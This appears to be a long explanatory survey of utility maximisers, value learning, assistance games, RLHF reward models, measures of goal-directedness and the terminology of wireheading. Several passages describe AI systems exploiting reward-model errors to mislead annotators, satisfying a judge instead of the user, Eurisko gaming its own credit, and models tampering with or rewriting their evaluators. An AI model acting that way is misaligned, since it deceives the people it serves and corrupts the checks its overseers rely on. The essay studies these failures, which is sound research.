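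Yudkowsky made the related objection that a value learner becomes less uncertain as it learns. Once nothing more is worth finding out, it simply maximises its expected utility, and people can't correct it any more easily than an agent with a fixed goal. Rohin replies that this does harm only if the agent's beliefs are wrong, because an agent that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need correcting. In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes never giving any hypothesis a probability of zero, and adding more complicated hypotheses when the simple ones explain people's behaviour badly. Rohin thinks this could work in principle but may need too much computation.

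That reply answers Yudkowsky's objection better than it answers Carey's. The controller in the example did allow that the householder might hate the schedule, but the 5 per cent probability it assigned was too low to make it wait.

### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both gain a point whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point for each mistake.

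AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go by searching through possible moves. The search requires predictions of what will happen after each move and what it will be worth, and here both depend on the hidden blueprint. The neural network therefore has four outputs. The first two, as in AlphaZero, suggest actions and estimate how well things will go from the current state. The third predicts what the person will do next. The fourth predicts the goal, as a probability for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations. This takes 11,000 numbers instead of a separate probability for each possible house. The third output supplies part of Dewey's P₁, and the fourth is a learned P₂.

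Separating prediction from action made a large difference. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement learning method that learns actions directly from rewards. Most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after adjustments, it contributed only 7 per cent of the house, compared with 27 per cent for AssistanceZero with the same simulated person.

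How the person is simulated also matters. Simulated builders that only maximised reward worked much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. The best ones combined planning with imitation of recordings from five volunteers. Laidlaw and colleagues used such a builder to compare AssistanceZero with two other assistants. One was trained to predict a builder's actions, much like autocomplete, and the other was a version of that assistant trained further to imitate an expert human helper.

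| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction and imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people built houses alone and with different helpers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The way it handled corrections impressed participants. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

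These results show that a machine can solve a large assistance game, which many researchers had doubted. They are weaker evidence about the failures described above, because the assistant learned to predict goals in a simulator that revealed the true blueprint to the training algorithm. Its test houses also came from the same collection as its training houses, so its prior was good, and it had no way to tamper with the blueprint. One variant shows how a small change can spoil the incentives. To reduce noise, the researchers tried using the standard method but rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They noted that such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

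### Reward models trained on human feedback

Developers of language models in 2026 also learn a scoring function from people, by a simpler method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

For example, if A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 73 per cent. Developers then use the reward model as the grader in reinforcement learning.

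Like a value learner, this method infers what people want from evidence about them, so nobody has to write the utility function by hand. Here too, the evidence does not fully determine the scores, since adding the same number to all of them changes none of the predictions. The main difference is that a reward model normally gives each answer one score, with no probabilities over rival scoring functions. Suppose 60 per cent of householders prefer a heated night and 40 per cent an unheated one. The reward model fits this by scoring the heated night 0.41 points higher, and a controller trained on these scores always heats. The scores would be the same if every householder leaned slightly towards heating, although asking them would be far less useful in that case.

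Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training a language model to produce highly rated single replies discourages it from asking questions, because the benefit of a question comes later in the conversation. The model can still learn to ask questions if annotators like replies that contain them.

A value learner updates its utility function while it acts, so it can have an incentive to influence what it learns. Developers usually fit a reward model first and hold it fixed while they train the language model. The language model can't change a fixed reward model, but it can exploit its errors. For example, the reward model can favor misleading answers because annotators sometimes prefer them. If developers then collect new comparisons of the language model's own answers, the next reward model also learns to favor the answers that deceived annotators.

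Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in assistance games instead. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and a second language model would play a user with a task that the assistant doesn't know. A third model, given the task description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Fooling the simulated user would therefore not increase the assistant's reward, and asking a question that clarifies the task would help it later in the conversation. But the judge is still a grader, and an assistant trained this way could learn to satisfy the judge instead of the user, as Højmark and colleagues' results for o3 suggest.

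## Whether every agent can be described as a utility maximiser

Somebody writes an O-maximiser's utility function, while a value learner works one out from evidence. In his 2011 draft, Dewey noticed that any agent, even a thermostat, behaves exactly like some O-maximiser. He had argued that reward maximisers tend to take over their rewards, and he wanted to show that O-maximisers have some typical behaviour too, but this observation meant that they have none.

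His construction starts with any agent A whose history determines its next action. Define

U(a₁e₁…aₘeₘ) = 1 if every action aₜ is the one A would take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

If an O-maximiser's utility function U assigns 1 to copying an agent A throughout and 0 to ever departing from A, the O-maximiser does what A does.

Suppose a thermostat switches on at 19°C or below and now reads 18°C. Every history in which the furnace stays off now is worth 0, while a score of 1 is still possible if it runs, so the maximiser runs the furnace. The world model has no effect on this decision, because the maximiser would run the furnace even if the model predicted that furnaces cool rooms. A wrong forecast can, however, change what the controller with the householder's table does.

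Tyler argued the same for any agent that a computer could simulate. A utility function can take the agent's sensory inputs and internal state, compute what the agent would do, and rank that action above the others. He applied this to robot vacuum cleaners and to the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends in proportion to the temperature.

Dewey's proof doesn't cover an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two actions. U could give 1 to both actions, but a maximiser would then be indifferent between them and need not choose each one half the time. In response to a similar case, Tyler argued that real machines contain no uncomputable source of randomness, so a full description of the machine would include whatever decides the toss.

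### Labels on choices already made

One critic told Tyler that the utilities in Dewey's construction are unnecessary. The maximiser runs a copy of A to find out what A would do, assigns that action a utility of 1, and then chooses the action with utility 1. It would behave identically if it performed A's action without assigning any utility. Tyler replied that the steps involving utility make the machine a utility maximiser, and that the construction only has to show that a maximiser with the same behaviour exists. The construction does show this, but U can't be used to find out what A does, because somebody has to know that before they can write U.

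Tyler compared the framework to a universal computer, which can imitate any other machine. Another critic thought translating an agent into a utility maximiser was like writing a spreadsheet program for a Turing machine, which is possible but mostly futile. The translation adds only a few fixed lines, which compare actions, to the original agent's program. This helps Tyler's case but also weakens it. If every agent has a translation only slightly longer than its own program, we learn nothing about a particular agent by finding one. A utility function is informative when it is much shorter than the behaviour it accounts for. The one for chess is far shorter than a complete table of moves.

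Critics also complained that a description that fits everything is no use for prediction. Tyler answered that Pythagoras' theorem is also a tautology but is still useful. He argued that splitting an agent into a utility function and beliefs separates the part that stays fixed from the part the environment changes, and shows which futures the agent steers towards.

The heating controller's table stays the same while the chance of cold changes every evening, so anyone who knows the table can predict how the controller will respond to a new forecast. Under Dewey's construction, however, the utility function contains the thermostat's whole switching rule, and the thermostat's beliefs affect nothing. One critic explained that the thermostat is a poor case because it can only switch a furnace on or off, and its switching rule already predicts when. Knowing what people want is more useful because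 they could do many things, and their aims rule most of them out.

### Alaska, Boston and California

In the standard theory, some preferences have no utility function. If a traveller prefers Alaska to Boston, Boston to California and California to Alaska, a utility function would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

Tyler imagined someone who drives from Boston to Alaska, from Alaska to California, and from California back to Boston, for ever. He thought that even this traveller has a utility function. If an outcome includes where the traveller came from, the function can give 1 to each leg of the trip, such as "Alaska, coming from Boston", and 0 to everything else.

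A critic objected that this changes the example, because circular preferences are supposed to hold wherever the traveller is. Suppose the traveller is always in Alaska. They would rather stay than go to Boston, and rather go to California than stay, but if they had to leave for Boston or California, they would choose Boston. The starting point is the same in all three cases, so including it doesn't help. Tyler responded by also including the menu of available options. If the options are Alaska and California, California gets 1, and if they are Boston and California, Boston gets 1.

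Adding detail to outcomes is sometimes plainly right. Tyler pointed out that somebody who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich may want jam next, and that preference is not inconsistent. He was also right that people's choices depend on the range of options available.

The standard definition leaves out the menu, meaning the set of available options, so that a few numbers can predict many choices. If a traveller has ten possible destinations, ten numbers determine the choice from all 1,013 menus that offer at least two of them. Once utilities can depend on the menu, each menu needs its own utilities, and the traveller's choices between pairs no longer predict what they will choose from three. The function also no longer separates preferences from mistakes. If a swindler talks the traveller into a string of bad deals, a function built to match those choices has to assign those deals high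 utility.

Dewey's utility functions score histories, and the percepts in a history can include the menu, so he didn't need to change any definitions and his construction never fails.

### Goals that a reward can't express

Dewey's result is about behaviour and leaves open whether a number can express every goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions the "reward hypothesis", that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. It draws on a 2023 proof by Bowling and colleagues, which treats a goal as a set of preferences over outcomes. The proof shows that a reward that depends only on the current situation can capture those preferences if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal indifference.

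Some goals break these axioms. Completeness requires a definite ranking, or indifference, between any two outcomes, but people may find happiness and justice impossible to compare, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. The independence axiom excludes goals that are sensitive to risk. For example, a householder might want a predictable heating bill and judge plans by the variance of their cost. One plan always costs £100, another always costs £200, and a third tosses a coin between them. The first two have no variance and the third has a variance of 2,500, so the householder ranks it last. But its expected utility is the average of the other two, and an average can't be lower than both. No utility function over bills gives this ranking. (One that also scored the coin toss could, which is Tyler's remedy again.)

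A controller that pursues a predictable bill still opens and shuts the boiler valve in some definite pattern, so Dewey's construction gives it a utility function. That function would describe the valve's movements but not why the householder wants them. Abel and colleagues recommend that designers learn what the axioms rule out and stay open to other ways of stating goals, such as constraints or logical conditions, though they don't propose abandoning rewards.

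### Would a capable agent have to obey the axioms?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines an argument inspired by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility. An agent might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for the original apple. It would then have the same apple and three pence less. According to the argument, violating any of the axioms of expected utility theory exposes an agent to sure losses of this kind, and capable systems will avoid such losses.

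Bales replies that nobody has found such a trap for the continuity axiom, which excludes outcomes infinitely better or worse than others. An agent that breaks it might pay a penny to avoid the risk of some disaster, whether that risk is 10 per cent or one in a billion. That looks foolish, but the penny buys a lower risk, so the agent isn't certain to end up worse off.

Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid every form of exploitation. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in highly competitive markets. Immunity only matters if somebody knows the agent's preferences and has the means to exploit them, and an exploiter can always lie or make threats instead, which works on perfect maximisers too. Full immunity would also require exact maximising over detailed descriptions of the world, which takes too much computation. Bales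 accepts the weaker claim that pressure to be competent pushes AI systems towards maximising expected utility, mainly in the situations they are likely to meet.

Bales's last objection again relies on redescribing outcomes. The fruit trader might value a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it is maximising expected utility after all. It also hasn't been exploited, since it paid three pence for three things it wanted. The argument therefore can't identify a loss without some limit on what counts as an outcome. Bales concludes that calling an AI system a maximiser is informative only alongside evidence about which utility functions it could have, for instance that they are simple. He suspects that such evidence might be more useful than the formal theory.

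### Comparing goals with mechanisms

Another way to make the attribution of a goal informative is to compare it with a mechanical explanation. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people describe a system in terms of goals when this helps them predict it. The paper compares two descriptions of a system, either as a device with a rule that links inputs to outputs, or as an agent with a goal for which it usually takes the best action. Each description starts with a probability of one half, which is then updated by Bayes' rule using the system's behaviour.

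A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent with a goal, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without looking ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the temperature near the set point" are about equally simple.

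Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Only the balloons could be goals. The device rules used the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. The numbers below are −ln of the probability that each description assigned to the path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
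| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path is about 940 times as probable if the triangle is an agent than if it is a device. The path that switches balloons is classified as the path of an agent only because the method allowed for changes of goal. When goals could not change, its score as an agent was 92.1, worse than its score as a device.

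These results depend on the list of goals, which didn't include avoiding walls. But adding Dewey's utility functions to the list wouldn't make everything an agent. There are about 10¹⁴ possible device rules, and a utility function that copies one of them needs as much detail as the rule itself. Such a function could explain running in circles as well as the device rule does, but no better.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how much better a utility function predicts behaviour than chance does. In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. They propose a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

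1. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This covers every level of competence without assuming anything else about the mouse.
2. From these behaviours they pick the one that predicts the mouse best. Here it also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
3. They subtract the score of a coin toss, ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19.

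A mouse that always gets the cheese and one that always avoids it both score 0.69, because the two behaviours are equally unlikely to happen by accident.

If the utility function could assign value to the agent's own actions, every deterministic agent would get the maximum score, as in Dewey's construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let users of the measure restrict it to other variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. The measure also depends only on behaviour, so the controller with the householder's table and the one with the bare rule "heat above one third" get the same score if they make the same decisions.

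Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. If the grid has a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, even wandering at random is an optimal way to reach the hole. The measure seems to handle this case, because it gives zero for anything the agent can't affect, and MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also object that a goal can be described at different levels of detail, which is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in the original grid doesn't show which. To find out, someone would have to swap the cheese for other food, and there is no end to the distinctions they could test.

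### Utility functions fitted to language models

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, but a researcher can ask it to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome x a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), chosen to fit

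P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

Unlike Dewey's construction, this one can fail to fit a model's choices, because each outcome keeps the same score whatever the alternatives are. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. When the question was open-ended, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

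The most disputed results are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned to N lives in different countries, and calculated that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. A difference of 2.3a gives a rate of ten, so modest shifts in the fitted utilities can change the rates a lot.

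Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare the same countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "no preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared. These results make it doubtful that the model would sacrifice ten lives for one, but they don't prove that it is indifferent, since training may have taught it to say that all lives count equally.

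The setting also affects the exchange rates between outcomes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) embedded the choices in tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Across five models, the outcomes stayed in broadly the same order, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47.

An assistant can ask a language model to estimate what its user would want, but these estimates may be inconsistent. If someone would pay £8 for a mug and £5 for a plate, they should be indifferent between keeping the mug and swapping it for the plate plus £3. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested models' estimates for this kind of consistency in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them.

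A utility function that fits a model's choices well may not predict what the model does in other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices across seven models. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models how important it was to perform well did improve their work, and judges preferred the resulting version 76.8 per cent of the time. Offering a harmful outcome made the work worse than offering no outcome.

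*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain results. These estimates describe the models' later actions substantially better than the preferences the models state. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. The models had stable preferences, such as preferring technical jobs to real estate, and these were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. This is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's result, because a utility function can predict which task a model will choose without predicting how well the model will do it.

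## Different names for the same parts

An AI researcher would call the heating controller an agent that collects reward from its environment. A control engineer would call it a controller that keeps down the cost of running a plant, and an economist might call it a decision-maker with beliefs and utilities. In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) argued that such differences obscure how much the fields share, and looked for terms that weren't specific to any of them. For example, he preferred "agent" to psychology's "organism" because it is hard to think of a machine as an organism.

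The table below draws on his comparison and on the lists of equivalent terms in Bertsekas (2018), *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*. The marks compare each term with the reinforcement learning term in its row: = means an exact equivalent, − means the same quantity with its sign reversed, and ≈ means a term that only looks equivalent.

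| Part of the design | Reinforcement learning | Control theory | Economics | Cybernetics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent acts on | Environment | = Plant, system | ≈ States of the world | = Environment, system | = Environment, world |
| Rule for choosing actions | Policy, actor | = Controller, control law | = Decision rule | = Regulator | = Policy |
| Score for one step | Reward | − Stage cost | = Payoff, utility in one period | ≈ Error | ≈ Utility |
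| Expected total from now on | Value function, critic | − Cost-to-go | = Value function | – | ≈ Expected utility |
| Estimating the present situation | Belief update | = State estimator | ≈ Beliefs | – | ≈ World model |
| Predicting what an action does | Transition model | = Plant model, dynamics | ≈ Beliefs | ≈ Internal model | ≈ World model |

Terms that match only approximately cause the most trouble. In decision theory, states of the world are things the chooser can't affect, such as a cold night, but the state of an environment also includes things the chooser can affect, such as the temperature of the house. A thermostat's error is a distance from a target, and it becomes a cost only after someone decides how bad each distance is.

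"Utility" is especially ambiguous. Sutton lists it as another name for reward, but also writes that economists call value functions utility functions. In the earlier example with fuel for only one night, heating tonight scores 6.2 for tonight alone and 10.7 with tomorrow included, and either number could be called its "utility". In AI safety, the word often means the score of a whole history, including past nights. Powell similarly complains in *Notational conflicts in the RL literature* that the standard model in reinforcement learning lists the reward for a single step but omits the objective of finding the policy with the best total.

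Sutton avoided the term "world model" for the part that predicts the effects of actions, because an agent's perception also holds much of its model of the world. A control engineer would separate the estimate that the room is now at 18.5°C from the prediction that an hour of heating will add two degrees. In AI safety, "world model" usually covers both.

A "critic" can either judge results or predict reward. In Russell and Norvig's learning agent, the critic judges results by a fixed outside standard, and Tyler used the word for the source of the reward when he discussed whether that source belonged inside the agent. In the actor-critic algorithms that Vernade and colleagues describe, the critic is a learned estimate of future reward.

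Control theory and reinforcement learning also use the same letters for different things. J is a cost to minimise in control theory but often a total reward to maximise in reinforcement learning. V stands for the value function in reinforcement learning, but in control theory it commonly stands for a Lyapunov function, which is used to prove that a system will stay near its target.

### Changing the sign

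In theory, replacing every cost with a negative reward, and maximising instead of minimising, doesn't change the best policy. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* for any total that is linear in the costs of the steps, including sums, discounted sums and averages.

People often change more than the sign. Control engineers usually want costs that are never negative and reach zero at the target. An engineer could get these from the householder's table by subtracting each score from 9, so that 8, 5, 0 and 9 become 1, 4, 9 and 0. Over ten nights, the best policy's 73 points become a cost of 17. This doesn't change which policy is best if the controller must run for all ten nights. But if it can shut down at the start for a total of 0, a controller using scores keeps running, because 73 points are better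 than 0, while one using costs shuts down, because a cost of 0 is better than 17.

Reinforcement learning researchers also usually discount later steps, while planners usually don't. In an example from Georgiev and colleagues, a robot starts at position 0 and has to reach position 5. A step taken at position x costs x + 1, so going straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Pushing against the wall at position 0 costs 1 per step forever, so without discounting the robot heads for the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot stays at the wall forever, because pushing against it costs 10 in total and reaching the goal costs about 11.4.

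Specialists can get the sign wrong too. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) defines the value of a state as the minimum expected future cost. It then gives a state far from the set point a lower value than one close to it, which would be right only if value meant expected reward. The next sentence correctly gives a lower value to an action that brings the system to its set point.

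### One model in economics and AI

Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to estimate people's preferences from records of their decisions. John Rust published an influential example in 1987. AI researchers call their version of the problem inverse reinforcement learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the two literatures as having nearly the same probabilistic structure but "completely different vocabularies", and aims to prove that their standard models are the same.

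Both models have to explain why people don't always choose the highest-scoring option. Suppose heating is worth 1 point to the householder on a certain kind of evening, and not heating is worth 0.

- In the economists' model, each option also gets a private "utility shock" that the observer can't see. Perhaps guests are coming, or the householder has a cold. The shocks average zero and follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. The householder always takes the option with the larger total, and this is heating 73 per cent of the time.
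- In the AI model, the householder chooses at random, and picks the probabilities that maximise the expected score plus the entropy of the choice. Always heating gives 1 + 0 = 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19. The best policy is to heat with probability 0.73, which gives 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31.

The average of the larger total in the first model is also 1.31. If Q(a) is the expected total score of action a, both models give

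P(a) = e^(Q(a)) / Σ e^(Q(b)) and V = ln Σ e^(Q(b)),

where the sums run over all available actions b. The second formula replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation, so the models also agree about decisions that affect later evenings. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) likewise treats them as one structural model.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that each field developed for what they consider the same fundamental problem. Both fields also ran into the obstacle that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

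The models still explain the unheated evenings differently. If the observer could see the guest list and the householder's temperature, the choices would become more predictable under the economists' model but stay random under the AI model. An observer who has only a record of the choices can't tell the two models apart.

### O-maximisers and observation

Tyler disliked the name "O-maximizer" in Dewey's 2011 draft because he thought it overlapped too much with "expected utility maximiser" and put too much stress on observation. Every O-maximiser does maximise expected utility. Its distinguishing feature is a utility function that scores interaction histories, which the "O" doesn't convey.

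Tyler's second objection was about the input to the utility function, which he wanted to include the agent's internal state as well as its senses. He thought that "observation" suggested an agent might maximise the unobserved, which he considered impossible. But an agent can act for the sake of something it predicts and will never observe, as in the example of the two pills. A better objection is that the name leaves out half of the history, since Dewey's function also takes the agent's actions as input.

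The published paper called the agent AI-OUM and used the longer name "observation-utility maximizer", which reduced the overlap but kept the word "observation". In a passage quoted by Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Dewey explained why the actions matter: if the agent tampers with its sensors, evidence of this will appear in its history, and a properly designed utility function will then treat the readings as unreliable.

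Curt Welch complained instead that Dewey had written a whole paper about reinforcement learning machines without using the term. Welch thought that all these agents were reward maximisers and would fail in the same way, so he wanted to keep the familiar name. Dewey needed a new one because he thought they would not, so using either name meant taking a side in their dispute.

### Value and values

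In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is the total reward that the agent can expect after taking it, whereas the values in "value learning" are what people care about. For example, if the house has fuel for two nights instead of one, heating tonight leaves fuel for tomorrow, so the value of heating tonight rises from 10.7 to 6.2 + 7.3 = 13.5, even though the householder's table and everything they care about have not changed.

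An agent that learns a value function in the first sense is therefore given its goal. A chess program can learn how promising each position is, but the goal of winning stays fixed. Dewey's value learner is uncertain about the goal itself, so it learns something closer to what reinforcement learning researchers would call the reward function.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that inverse reinforcement learning treats a person's reward as their utility, and so conflates what people find rewarding with what they value. Someone can find cigarettes rewarding, for instance, without valuing smoking. The paper also objects that a single scale of utility loses the hierarchical structure of people's values. If comfort matters to the householder only because it helps a sick child sleep, the scores of 8 and 0 for a cold night don't record that.

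Researchers have since defined functions for the second sense of "value" too. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a "value alignment function", which measures how well something accords with a particular value, and a "value system function", which represents how an agent ranks things overall, given how important each value is to it. Neither is a value function in the reinforcement learning sense.

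### Wireheading

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would keep pressing a lever that sent current through an electrode into the reward centre of their brains. Yampolskiy recounts that the rats would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever and lost interest in food and water. He also applies the term "wireheading" to human behaviour such as taking drugs, counterfeiting money and cheating in exams.

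Both of his historical examples from machines come from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries and improve its own rules. In one, a rule searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, so it shared the credit. In the other, Eurisko began to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then did nothing for the rest of the night.

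By 2011 people were also using "wireheading" for agents that fake their observations. One reader of Dewey's draft objected that an agent with a video screen in front of its cameras isn't wireheading, because it doesn't alter its utility register. Tyler suggested calling such cases "the Pornography Problem", by analogy with images that stand in for a sexual partner, but preferred to keep "the Wirehead Problem" as the general name. Ring and Orseau called faking observations delusion, and Hibbard called it "self-delusion" in his 2012 paper *Model-based Utility Functions*. Yampolskiy later called it "indirect wireheading".

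| What the agent does | Example | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the reward directly | The controller types its own marks | Wireheading, reward tampering |
| Changes its own goal | Eurisko rewards itself for avoiding errors | Wireheading |
| Fakes its observations | A robot puts a screen in front of its camera | Self-delusion, indirect wireheading, the Pornography Problem |
| Exploits a poor measure of the goal | The controller heats only the hall, where the householder stands to enter the marks | Reward hacking |

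In 2013 Hibbard defended the wider use with an analogy. The lever increases the rat's reward, and the delusion box increases the reward that a reward maximiser observes, so the two cases match precisely. The match is not exact for agents without a reward signal, but they can be offered the same box, so Hibbard considered the box a natural way to extend the idea to them.

Whether a design prevents wireheading depends on how wireheading is defined. If it means seizing a reward, Dewey's O-maximiser avoids it because it has no reward to seize. If it also includes faking observations, an O-maximiser that scores thermometer readings can still wirehead. For example, one built to cool the planet could put its thermometers in liquid nitrogen. Two people could therefore agree that a utility function prevents wireheading but disagree about whether such a machine would do this.

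Recent papers mostly use "reward hacking" as the general term, but they draw the boundaries differently. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reserves "wireheading" for interference with how rewards are computed or observed, and counts it as a kind of reward hacking. It makes the distinction because exploiting a poor measure calls for a better one, while wireheading calls for a system in which the agent can't control its reward signal.

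*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a model write access to the program that evaluates it, and calls the resulting corruption of the evaluator "reward hacking". *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) also uses "reward hacking" as the general term, but uses "reward tampering" for behaviour that Denison and colleagues produced in language models in 2024. So a model that rewrites its own tests is wireheading by the 2025 definition and reward hacking in both 2026 papers. To compare results across these papers, a reader has to check what each model could change.

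### Utility, pleasure and utilitarianism

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, used "utility" for the tendency of something to produce happiness. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing for everyone affected. Utilities in decision theory need not have anything to do with happiness, although the label "How happy I will be in such a state" in Russell and Norvig's diagram can suggest otherwise. Yampolskiy, who uses "reward function" and "utility function" interchangeably, warned against making the same mistake about reward. He knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain, so he had no reason to believe that it would suffer when it lost points.

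Suppose a lodger who feels the cold moves into the house. The householder's table covers only the householder's comfort and fuel, so a controller that uses it maximises expected utility but ignores the lodger. A utilitarian would count the lodger's comfort too. A utility function can also include rules that utilitarians reject, such as a one-point penalty for every lie, even one that affects nobody. Hibbard's (2014) book on ethical AI accordingly has separate sections called "Utility-Maximizing Agents" and "Utilitarian Ethics for AI".

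Many objections to utilitarianism therefore don't apply to the agent design. Someone who thinks it is wrong to harm one person to benefit many can object to a utility function that permits this and still accept the rule of maximising expected utility.

The objection that some values have no common scale does apply, because the design needs a single number for each outcome. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found many utility-based approaches to learning values and ethics in the research it reviewed, some of which give utility several dimensions. If heating scores 6 for comfort and 2 for thrift, and not heating scores 3 and 8, neither option is better on both. The controller can't choose between them by maximising expected utility until somebody decides how much comfort a point of thrift is worth.

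## Who arrived at the design first

Tim Tyler, who published essays on machine intelligence on his own websites, read the draft of Dewey's paper in April 2011. He commented that its O-maximisers did "the exact same thing" as his earlier "agent cybernetic diagrams" and his wirehead analysis, but he granted that the value learners went beyond his work. The comment was friendly, and he was glad that people at the Singularity Institute had reached much the same position. But it was also a claim about who came first, and most of it can be checked against dated documents.

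### April to September 2011

Tyler started his Usenet thread about the draft on 25 April. Later that day he posted a link to his wirehead analysis, so that page was online by then. It is uncertain how much older the page was, because he wrote only that he had done something "remarkably similar a while back", and his essay *The Wirehead Problem* is undated.

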